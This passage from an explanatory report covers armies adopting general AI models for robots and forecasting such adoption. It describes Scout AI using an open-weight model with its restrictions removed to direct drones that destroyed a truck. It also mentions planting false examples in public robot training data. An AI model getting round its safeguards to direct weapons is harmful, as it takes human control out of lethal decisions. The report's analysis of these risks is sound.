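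Public evidence for China shows trials and attempted purchases for office work, planning and vehicles, but it does not establish operational use. A tender shows only that a military wants to buy something, and Norinco's vehicle was a manufacturer's exhibit. China's army publishes much less than the Pentagon, so a lack of public evidence is a weaker sign that it is not using the models.

### Robots run by general models

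The general models that soldiers use at a desk produce text, but engineers can train a similar model to control a robot. This kind of model, often called a vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. RT-2, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2023, shows the basic method. Its engineers took a model already trained on web images and text and trained it further on recordings of people operating a robot arm.

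A language model chooses each piece of text from a fixed list, so the engineers turned movements into entries on such a list. They divided the range of each kind of movement, such as left to right, into 256 steps. If the range runs from a to b and the model chooses step k, counting from 0, the arm moves by

a + (k + ½)(b − a) ÷ 256.

Suppose the arm can move up to 5 centimeters left (−5) or right (+5) at a time. If the model chooses step 192, the arm moves about 2.5 centimeters to the right. The camera then takes a new picture and the model chooses again.

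The robot can use what the model learned from the web, so an operator can ask for an object that never appeared in the robot's own training, and the model may still recognize it. In DeepMind's tests, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier model. However, it only applied the motions in its robot data to new things and did not learn new motions from the web.

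Speed was another weakness. The largest version of RT-2 chose a movement one to three times a second. Even at the faster rate, a vehicle traveling at 10 meters a second would cover more than 3 meters between decisions. Later models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, plan a short burst of movements at once and can send up to 50 commands a second. Another solution is to use a large, slow model to choose what to do and smaller models or an ordinary autopilot to drive.

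The most complete military example comes from Scout AI, one of the three companies whose driving software the Army began testing on infantry vehicles in 2025. In a demonstration at a California base, reported by WIRED in February 2026, a person typed an order to send out a ground vehicle and two drones and destroy a blue truck near an airfield. A model with more than 100 billion parameters turned the order into tasks, and smaller models of about 10 billion parameters ran on the machines. The vehicle drove down a dirt road and released the drones, which found the truck, and one of them flew at it and blew it up.

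Scout's large model was an open-weight one, and the company had removed its restrictions. The choice makes sense for a machine that must work under jamming, because the model can run on a computer that the army carries with it. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller models each need about

10 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 billion bytes

of memory, or 5 gigabytes, which fits on a small computer in a vehicle. The large one needs ten times that, still within reach of a single powerful machine at a base. A hosted model would need a connection, and its supplier might refuse the job.

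In a more limited trial, the Pentagon has invited companies to compete for up to $100 million by developing voice control for drone swarms. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was supporting two of the selected teams, and that its models would only translate a commander's spoken orders into instructions for the drones' own software. Under that plan, OpenAI's models would not fly the drones or choose their targets.

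Scout's demonstration went further than anything in the rescue contests, because software found the target and carried out the attack. But the company chose the site, the person giving the order described the truck and its location, and nobody was trying to hide it. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails half the time would still pass one test half the time. NIST requires at least ten repetitions even for a stair-climbing test. No company has published results from repeated trials of a general model that controls a weapon, or shown that such a model can tell a soldier from a civilian when the soldier is trying to deceive it. It is also unclear whether a general model drives better off-road than specialized software such as RACER's.

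Righetti and Boulanin warn that open models that work with many kinds of robot and sensor are becoming "misuse-ready", because they need less engineering before somebody can misuse them. They also warn that an attacker could plant false examples in the public data that engineers use to train robots. An army that adopts a model trained on that data would inherit the weakness.

### How this differs from the robotics cases

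A language model needs far less adaptation for a headquarters than a rescue robot needs for a battlefield, because a staff officer summarizes a report in much the same way as an accountant does. Kitware had to retrain the xView2 programs because bombed streets look different from flooded ones, and CSIRO had to replace its robots' motors. For Claude, much of the work was administrative. Anthropic needed an 18-month review to get its Top Secret clearance, and it offered the government a version with looser restrictions. Maven changed suppliers quickly, which suggests that the models are fairly interchangeable in this role. Michael said some Maven users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either, though he was involved in a dispute and had an interest in saying so. Driving a vehicle is different, because a general model has to handle the same ditches, dust and tall grass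 as every earlier program.

The difference in hardware is just as large. An army can give thousands of people access to a new model through computers they already have, whereas Overland AI's Marine contract provided only about a dozen vehicles. This advantage also disappears when the model has to operate a machine, because someone must build, fuel and repair it.

Control over access is more concentrated than in open-source robotics, because a handful of companies decide who gets the best closed models. If all of them had insisted on Anthropic's two bans, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, compel a company to supply it, or make do with open-weight models. But only one company refused, and the effect was roughly that of SCHAFT's decision to turn down DARPA's money, which DARPA then gave to other teams. Anthropic's refusal set the Pentagon back some months of work and cost the company,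 by its own account, billions of dollars in business, but it did not deprive the military of frontier AI. Michael concluded that depending on a single model had been a mistake, and the next refusal will disrupt a department with several suppliers less. Robot makers' pledges not to arm their products have the same weakness unless nearly all the capable firms join.

The military, as the buyer, has changed the most. The Army dropped its self-driving system in 2011 partly because it had never agreed on what the system was for. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through all the services. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’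 of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Vincent (2026) obtained the schedule for the Autonomous Warfare Command and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The services were to receive directions on career fields for robotics by December 4, 2026. The project's leaders plan to consult Congress about the command's buying powers by the end of the year and send Trump their choice of commander by January 7. They want the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. It would have a four-star commander and its own budget, which the Army's navigation system lacked when it needed someone to defend it.

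The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and creating it requires a law. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act, but these may not amount to the independent authority he described. Former defense officials told The Intercept that the plans invite waste and fraud, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Hegseth also put Elon Musk and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, among the leaders of a 120-day study of future warfare, so the Pentagon will be taking advice from people who run or founded companies that sell to it.

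A willing buyer can shorten the search for a customer, which took Overland and others years, but it cannot make a machine reliable. The command's stated mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. For now, that goal favors piloted drones like Ukraine's over robots that need a general model to interpret orders.

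## Forecasting military use from the robotics record

Past transfers to military use help forecast whether units of the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will go to war with robots that run on general AI models. But a forecaster has to decide in advance which event counts, and has to remember that histories mainly cover the programs whose results reached an army.

### Dates and lags

The table gives the earliest known dates for eight programs. "None found" means that public accounts of the program contain no sign of the event. "Not established" means that the event may well have happened but has no reliable public date. A purchase is an order for equipment, not a research or prototype contract.

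| Program | Civilian demonstration | First military trial | First purchase | First operational use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackBot at the World Trade Center | September 2001 | Not established | Not established | July 2002 |
| NIST's tests for rescue robots | 2005 (work began) | 2011 or later | 2011 or later | Not established |
| Self-driving races | October 2005 | By 2011 (Marine prototypes) | June 2026 | None found |
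| PX4 autopilot | 2012 (first release) | Not established | By July 2025 | Not established |
| UAV Challenge and ArduPilot | 2014 | Not established | None needed (free software) | By February 2025 |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge | June 2015 | July 2024 | None found | None found |
| xView2 | January 2020 | None found for war (literature search, October 2022; Air Force-funded study, December 2022) | None found | None found in war |
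| Subterranean Challenge | September 2021 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

PackBot's ten-month lag between New York and Afghanistan is the shortest, but it is the least useful for forecasting. The robot did almost nothing in New York, and the Army would very probably have taken it to Afghanistan anyway. A lag can be measured between any two events, so it is useful only when there is already evidence that the first contributed to the second.

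Estimates of how long robotics takes to reach military use depend heavily on which events are chosen, as the self-driving races show. A forecaster could measure from the failed race of 2004, Stanley's win in 2005 or the Urban Challenge of 2007 to the Marine prototypes of 2011, the Army exercises of 2025 or the production order of 2026. The results range from 4 to 22 years. DARPA counts 20 years, which fits the time from Stanley's win to the Army exercises, while counting from the 2004 race gives 21.

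The disaster-mapping dataset xBD has moved toward military use more slowly than self-driving vehicles did, when similar events are compared. xBD came out in 2019, and Knight answered the Pentagon inquiry about detecting battle damage in October 2022, three years later. That lag is much shorter than the one between the first self-driving race and soldiers sending a vehicle into a minefield, but a request for a literature search is a very different event. Military interest in self-driving vehicles came before the first race, so their lag to a first inquiry is less than zero. No soldiers are known to have used xBD's software in a combat exercise, so its lag to that stage is at least seven years so far.

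Forecasting questions need to define even "operational use". According to AFCEA, the Defense Innovation Unit tested its xView2 prototype in fall 2020 and hoped to have a more finished operational version the next year. A forecast that the Pentagon would use the software in real emergencies would have come true within a year of the contest. As far as anyone outside the military can tell, the Pentagon has still not used it in war.

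### How the table can mislead

Each program is in the table because someone had reason to think its results had reached an army or might do so. The table therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a civilian program is to lead to military use. Suppose 200 civilian robotics programs ran and 20 of them contributed to a military product. A historian who wrote about eight of those 20 would find a transfer in every case, although the true rate was one in ten.

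To estimate the chance, a forecaster needs a group that somebody chose before knowing the outcome. The 23 vehicles that started the 2005 desert race are such a group. One of them, TerraMax, appears to have led to a military prototype, which gives

1 ÷ 23 ≈ 4%.

That figure is a minimum, because nobody has published a follow-up of the other 22. TerraMax's success is also unrepresentative, because its manufacturer already supplied the Marines.

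The table is a better guide to lags, because only completed transfers have a lag to measure. But these cases still make lags look too short, because a transfer that takes 40 years cannot yet appear in a record that begins around 2000.

Unfinished cases need to count as "not yet". Leaving them out can change the answer a good deal, as the lag to operational use in war shows:

| Program | Years from demonstration to use in war, as of December 2026 |
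|---|---|
| PackBot | 0.8 |
| ArduPilot | 10.4 |
| xView2 | More than 6.8 |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge | More than 11 |
| Self-driving races | More than 21 |

The two finished cases have a median lag of 5.6 years. Counting the three unfinished cases raises the median to at least 10.4 years. With five cases, the median is the third-shortest lag, and even if an army used xView2's programs in a war tomorrow, the three shortest would be 0.8, 6.8 and 10.4 years. If xView2 takes longer than ArduPilot did, the median will be higher still.

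Statisticians often go further with the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the shares of waiting cases that get past each event. Four of the five programs were still waiting after PackBot's ten months. At 10.4 years, xView2 no longer counts because nobody has been able to watch it for that long, and two of the remaining three programs were still waiting after ArduPilot's date. The estimated share still unused is

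4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 53%.

The curve doesn't fall below half anywhere in the rest of the table, so there is still no median after 21 years. A curve based on two events is far too weak to rely on, but a forecast of 5.6 years would clearly be wrong. Removing PackBot because its link is weak would also remove the only short lag.

A lack of military use is informative only after enough time has passed. The Triage Challenge held its final in November 2026, so a month without military use doesn't show whether the transfer will be fast or slow. Some recorded dates of first military use are also too late. ArduPilot was found in a captured drone in February 2025, but soldiers may have been flying it for years by then.

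The rows also depend on one another. DARPA paid for the development of PackBot, the races, the Robotics Challenge and the Subterranean Challenge. KAIST competed in both the Robotics Challenge and the Subterranean Challenge. Field AI has ties to both RACER and the Subterranean Challenge, so a careless count would include the same company twice. If the outcomes of n programs have an average correlation of ρ, they provide as much information about the average as

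n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent programs. At a correlation of 0.5, the four DARPA programs are worth only 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6.

Shared demand may matter even more than shared funding. The self-driving races, PX4, ArduPilot and the Robotics Challenge began to show results between 2005 and 2015, but each reached its latest milestone in the table between July 2024 and June 2026. Their lags, in order of starting date, are about 21, 13, 10 and 9 years. Lags will shrink in this way for any set of programs with different starting dates and roughly the same end date, so the pattern is not by itself evidence that armies are adopting civilian robotics faster. The war in Ukraine probably explains much of the clustering of the latest milestones, along with the greater attention that reporters now pay to military robots. If so, the time since a demonstration is a poor predictor of military use, and a forecaster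 should ask when an army started to want the technology badly.

### Congress's goal for 2015

Congress's goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 is a useful test because it had a number and a date. Lawmakers presumably thought the goal was achievable, which makes it close to a forecast.

The U.S. Congress's goal covers only ground combat vehicles, which the law defines as vehicles that the Army acquired through Future Combat Systems. People remember the goal as broader, and FedScoop described it in 2020 as a plan for 30% of all Army vehicles to have no driver behind the wheel.

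The Army blamed cost and technical difficulty for the goal's failure, Defense Daily reported. But remotely controlled vehicles would have counted under the law, and soldiers had been driving small robots that way since 2002, so the slow progress of autonomy cannot be the whole reason. The Army also never received the planned fleet. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Future Combat System (FCS)* (2009) reports that Defense Secretary Robert Gates criticized the program for having no role for the mine-resistant vehicles that had proved themselves in the wars of the time. The Pentagon cancelled the program's manned vehicles, and the Army had to start again with a new design and competitive bids. Because the goal was a third of a fleet that did not exist, a strict judge would have had to declare the forecasting question void.

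The unmanned programs took longer to fail. According to GAO, General Dynamics had to keep building the navigation system to Future Combat Systems requirements even after the Army dropped that program. In November 2009 the Army began leading work on a document to define what the services needed from unmanned systems, and officials were still revising it in August 2012. The Army's next attempt included a heavy robotic vehicle of 20 to 30 tons, with a weapon able to defeat every known enemy armored vehicle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*. The Army cancelled that program too.

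A forecaster in 2000 who considered only how fast robots were improving would have missed most of this. It would have been more useful to ask whether the parent program would survive. If a large program has just a 5% chance of cancellation each year, its chance of lasting 15 years is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%.

The forecast would have been worse than a coin toss before anyone considered whether the robots would work.

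### Patents and electricity

In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Stefka Schmid, Thea Riebe and Christian Reuter studied whole classes of patents to avoid picking only successful cases. They collected 5,365 patents for AI or for weapons and ammunition, filed in EU countries and published between January 2008 and June 2018. Of these, 724 cited earlier patents, with 2,438 citations in total: 1,890 by weapons patents, 524 by AI patents and 24 of unknown origin. None of the citations connected AI with weapons.

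Schmid and her colleagues then sorted German patent holders into civilian and defense companies, partly by their arms sales, and found that the two groups almost never cited each other's patents. In the few pairs of AI patents that linked the two groups, civilian companies were citing defense companies. Rheinmetall, a German arms maker, cited its own patents 231 times. The researchers concluded that their results contradict the idea that AI moves easily from civilian to military industry.

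Zero out of 1,890 looks like strong evidence. If the citations were independent, a true rate of

3 ÷ 1,890 ≈ 0.16%

would have produced at least one link 95% of the time. But patents miss free downloads such as ArduPilot and xBD, and knowledge that moves with people, as Overland AI's did with its founder. A patent on driving software for an army truck would probably fall outside both of the study's categories. The study also leaves out secret patents and those filed only in the United States or China. It is good evidence that European weapons makers were not openly building on AI patents before mid-2018, and weak evidence about anything else. Schmid's team did find military and civilian AI projects side by side at a German research institute, Fraunhofer IOSB, where knowledge can pass between colleagues without a patent.

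In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) follow a single technology, electricity, over a much longer period and compare AI to it. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and delivers its full benefits only after people reorganize their work around it. Ding and Dafoe theorize that such technologies change armies over decades, through many modest improvements and more productive factories. They expect the countries with the strongest civilian industries to benefit most.

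Their best example is radio:

| Event | Year | Years since 1888 |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich Hertz demonstrates radio waves | 1888 | 0 |
| The British fleet has wireless telegraphs | 1900 | 12 |
| First use in war, between Russia and Japan | 1904 | 16 |
| The Royal Navy has a patchy global network | 1914 | 26 |
| Germany equips its whole air force with radio | 1938 | 50 |

The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Autonomy faces a similar obstacle, according to SIPRI, because some military professionals see certain autonomous capabilities as a threat to their professional ethos. Submarines, which had few uses outside war, spread faster than radio. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913.

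Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s. They estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They were predicting when AI would transform armies, not when armies would first use it, so the Pentagon's routine use of chatbots in 2026 does not refute the estimate. A better objection is that they chose electricity because it did transform war, which is the selection problem again. They accept that one case is limited evidence and that societies may now be adopting new technologies faster.

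Experts can badly misjudge the uses of a new technology. In the late nineteenth century, many people expected electric ray weapons. B. A. Fiske, a naval officer who did more than almost anyone to bring electricity into the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". That year, the Russian military jammed the radios of Japanese battleships.

### Access, adaptation, adoption and use

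A forecaster can handle these problems better by splitting military use into four steps, all of which have to happen before a stated deadline. Access means that an armed force can get the technology. Adaptation means that engineers make it work well enough under military conditions. Adoption means that a service buys it or otherwise gives it to regular units. Use means that a unit takes it on a real operation.

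Each step gets a probability that assumes the earlier ones have succeeded. With purely illustrative numbers, the chance of use is

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.27.

If a new command with its own budget raised the chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.9, the result would be

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.48.

Making access certain would raise the original figure only from 0.27 to 0.28. Adoption matters far more in this example, although much of the public argument about military AI concerns access, such as which company will sell to the Pentagon.

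The robotics programs stalled at different steps. The Army had access to self-driving technology from the start and adapted much of it, but failed to adopt it. xView2's programs have mostly stalled at adaptation, partly because, as *Open Access Battle Damage Detection* notes, researchers have no benchmark for war damage comparable to xBD. Training images from a region are also usually unavailable before the damage happens there, according to SBIR's summary of the proposal for Kitware's later project. SBIR is the federal program that funds research by small companies. Humanoids are also stuck at adaptation, since the ones in Ukraine couldn't keep out dust.

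A forecaster who multiplies probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps, because ten steps with a 90% chance each give only 35%. The estimate for each step should also assume that the earlier steps have happened. For example, an army that has already paid to adapt a machine is more likely to buy it than one that hasn't.

There may also be more than one route to the same capability. Ukrainian soldiers could use ArduPilot without any purchase. In March 2022, seven months before Knight finished the Pentagon's literature search, the company Scale AI started collecting images of places in Ukraine where it expected heavy military activity, according to Defense One's *How AI Could Predict The Damage to Ukraine from Russian Missiles* (2023). It trained a model on pictures of actual battle damage. Someone who watched only the programs that grew out of xBD would have missed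 this. If the main route has a 27% chance and a second one has a 10% chance of succeeding when the main route fails, the total is

0.27 + 0.73 × 0.10 ≈ 0.34.

### A question about frontier AI

Will a US military unit use an uncrewed vehicle directed by a general-purpose AI model in a combat operation by December 31, 2028? This is a better question to forecast than "Will the military use frontier AI in robots?", which is too vague.

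The model must have learned from a broad range of text and images before any training on robot or military data. It must choose the vehicle's route, movements or sequence of tasks without a person approving each one. The operation must be against a real opponent. An official document, or reports by two independent news organizations that identify the system, must be published as evidence by June 30, 2029. The extra six months allow for slow disclosure.

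Exercises, company demonstrations and use by Ukraine's forces would not count. Neither would a model that only translates spoken orders for a drone's ordinary autopilot, which was OpenAI's planned role in the Pentagon's swarm competition. The vehicle would not need to carry a weapon or choose a target, so a scout or a supply truck would count.

The following estimates are judgments, not measurements:

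| Step | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.97 | Scout AI has already used an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw |
| Adaptation | 0.6 | One public success, against a truck that nobody was hiding |
| Adoption | 0.5 | The Pentagon is eager to buy, but earlier orders came slowly and were small |
| Use | 0.4 | A suitable operation, a willing commander and public evidence must all come in time |

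Together they give

0.97 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 12%.

A special operations unit might also take a prototype to war before any regular purchase. If the main route fails, a 5% chance of that raises the total to about 16%. This estimate is very uncertain. For the main route alone, someone more optimistic might choose 0.99, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which multiply to 39%, while a pessimist might choose 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which multiply to 2%. Splitting the forecast into steps at least lets them see that they disagree mainly about the steps other than access.

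If the question were reworded slightly to ask about a general model that helps analyze intelligence during an operation, the answer would already be "yes".

### Are the robotics lags too long a guide?

PackBot, whose link is doubtful, is the only program in the table with a recorded lag of less than ten years between demonstration and operational use. Scout AI's demonstration was in February 2026, so the deadline allows less than three years. Judging by the robotics record alone, even 16% looks too high.

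General models will probably reach military use faster than robots did. The Pentagon was using Claude within about two years of ChatGPT's release, because desk work required little adaptation or new hardware. General models can also write software, so they may shorten the work of adapting other machines. And if much of the lag in robotics came from a lack of demand, it makes little sense to forecast a 20-year delay after a demonstration when the military already wants the technology.

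Even with a better model, an army still has to waterproof its robots, train mechanics and persuade sergeants to trust the machines. Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told FedScoop in 2020 that technical challenges were especially serious on the ground. She also doubted that unmanned vehicles would reduce the mental burden on soldiers, because relieving a commander of supervising every truck may only shift the work to subordinates. The RACER exercises have since weakened her point about technical challenges but not the one about workload. Ding and Dafoe also warn against confusing rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption across an army.

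The robotics lags are too long to apply to desk work, and a forecaster should ignore them there. They are still a reasonable starting point for predicting how long moving machines will take to adapt, because the ditches, dust and enemies are the same. They are probably too long for predicting adoption, given the change in demand since 2022, so the estimate above gives adoption an even chance within two years. That would have been far too high for the Army of 2011.

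### Signs to watch

News should change a forecast only if it bears on one of the four steps.

| Step | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Better open-weight models that fit on a vehicle's own computer | Licenses or export rules that keep such models from US contractors |
| Adaptation | Independent testers publish repeated trials, including the failures | Developers return to specialized software for driving |
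| Adoption | A formal requirement, a budget line, and orders that include spares and training | Prototype contracts that end without a production order |
| Use | Units keep using the machines after the company's engineers go home | Units leave them behind when they deploy |

Announcements of large contracts deserve less weight than they usually get, because the headline figure is often the maximum the contract allows. A literature search like Knight's should hardly change a forecast, because the person who requests it gives up nothing and the Pentagon asks about many things it never buys.

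Personnel changes are a sign of adoption that is easy to overlook. In 1899 Congress merged the US Navy's corps of engineers with its line officers, on the principle that every naval officer now had to be something of an engineer. Britain founded a corps in 1942 to maintain and repair its army's electrical and mechanical equipment, and by May 1945 the corps had 158,000 officers and men. Armies do not train that many people to maintain prototypes. The number of people the services assign to their planned robotics careers will be better evidence of adoption than more videos of drone strikes.
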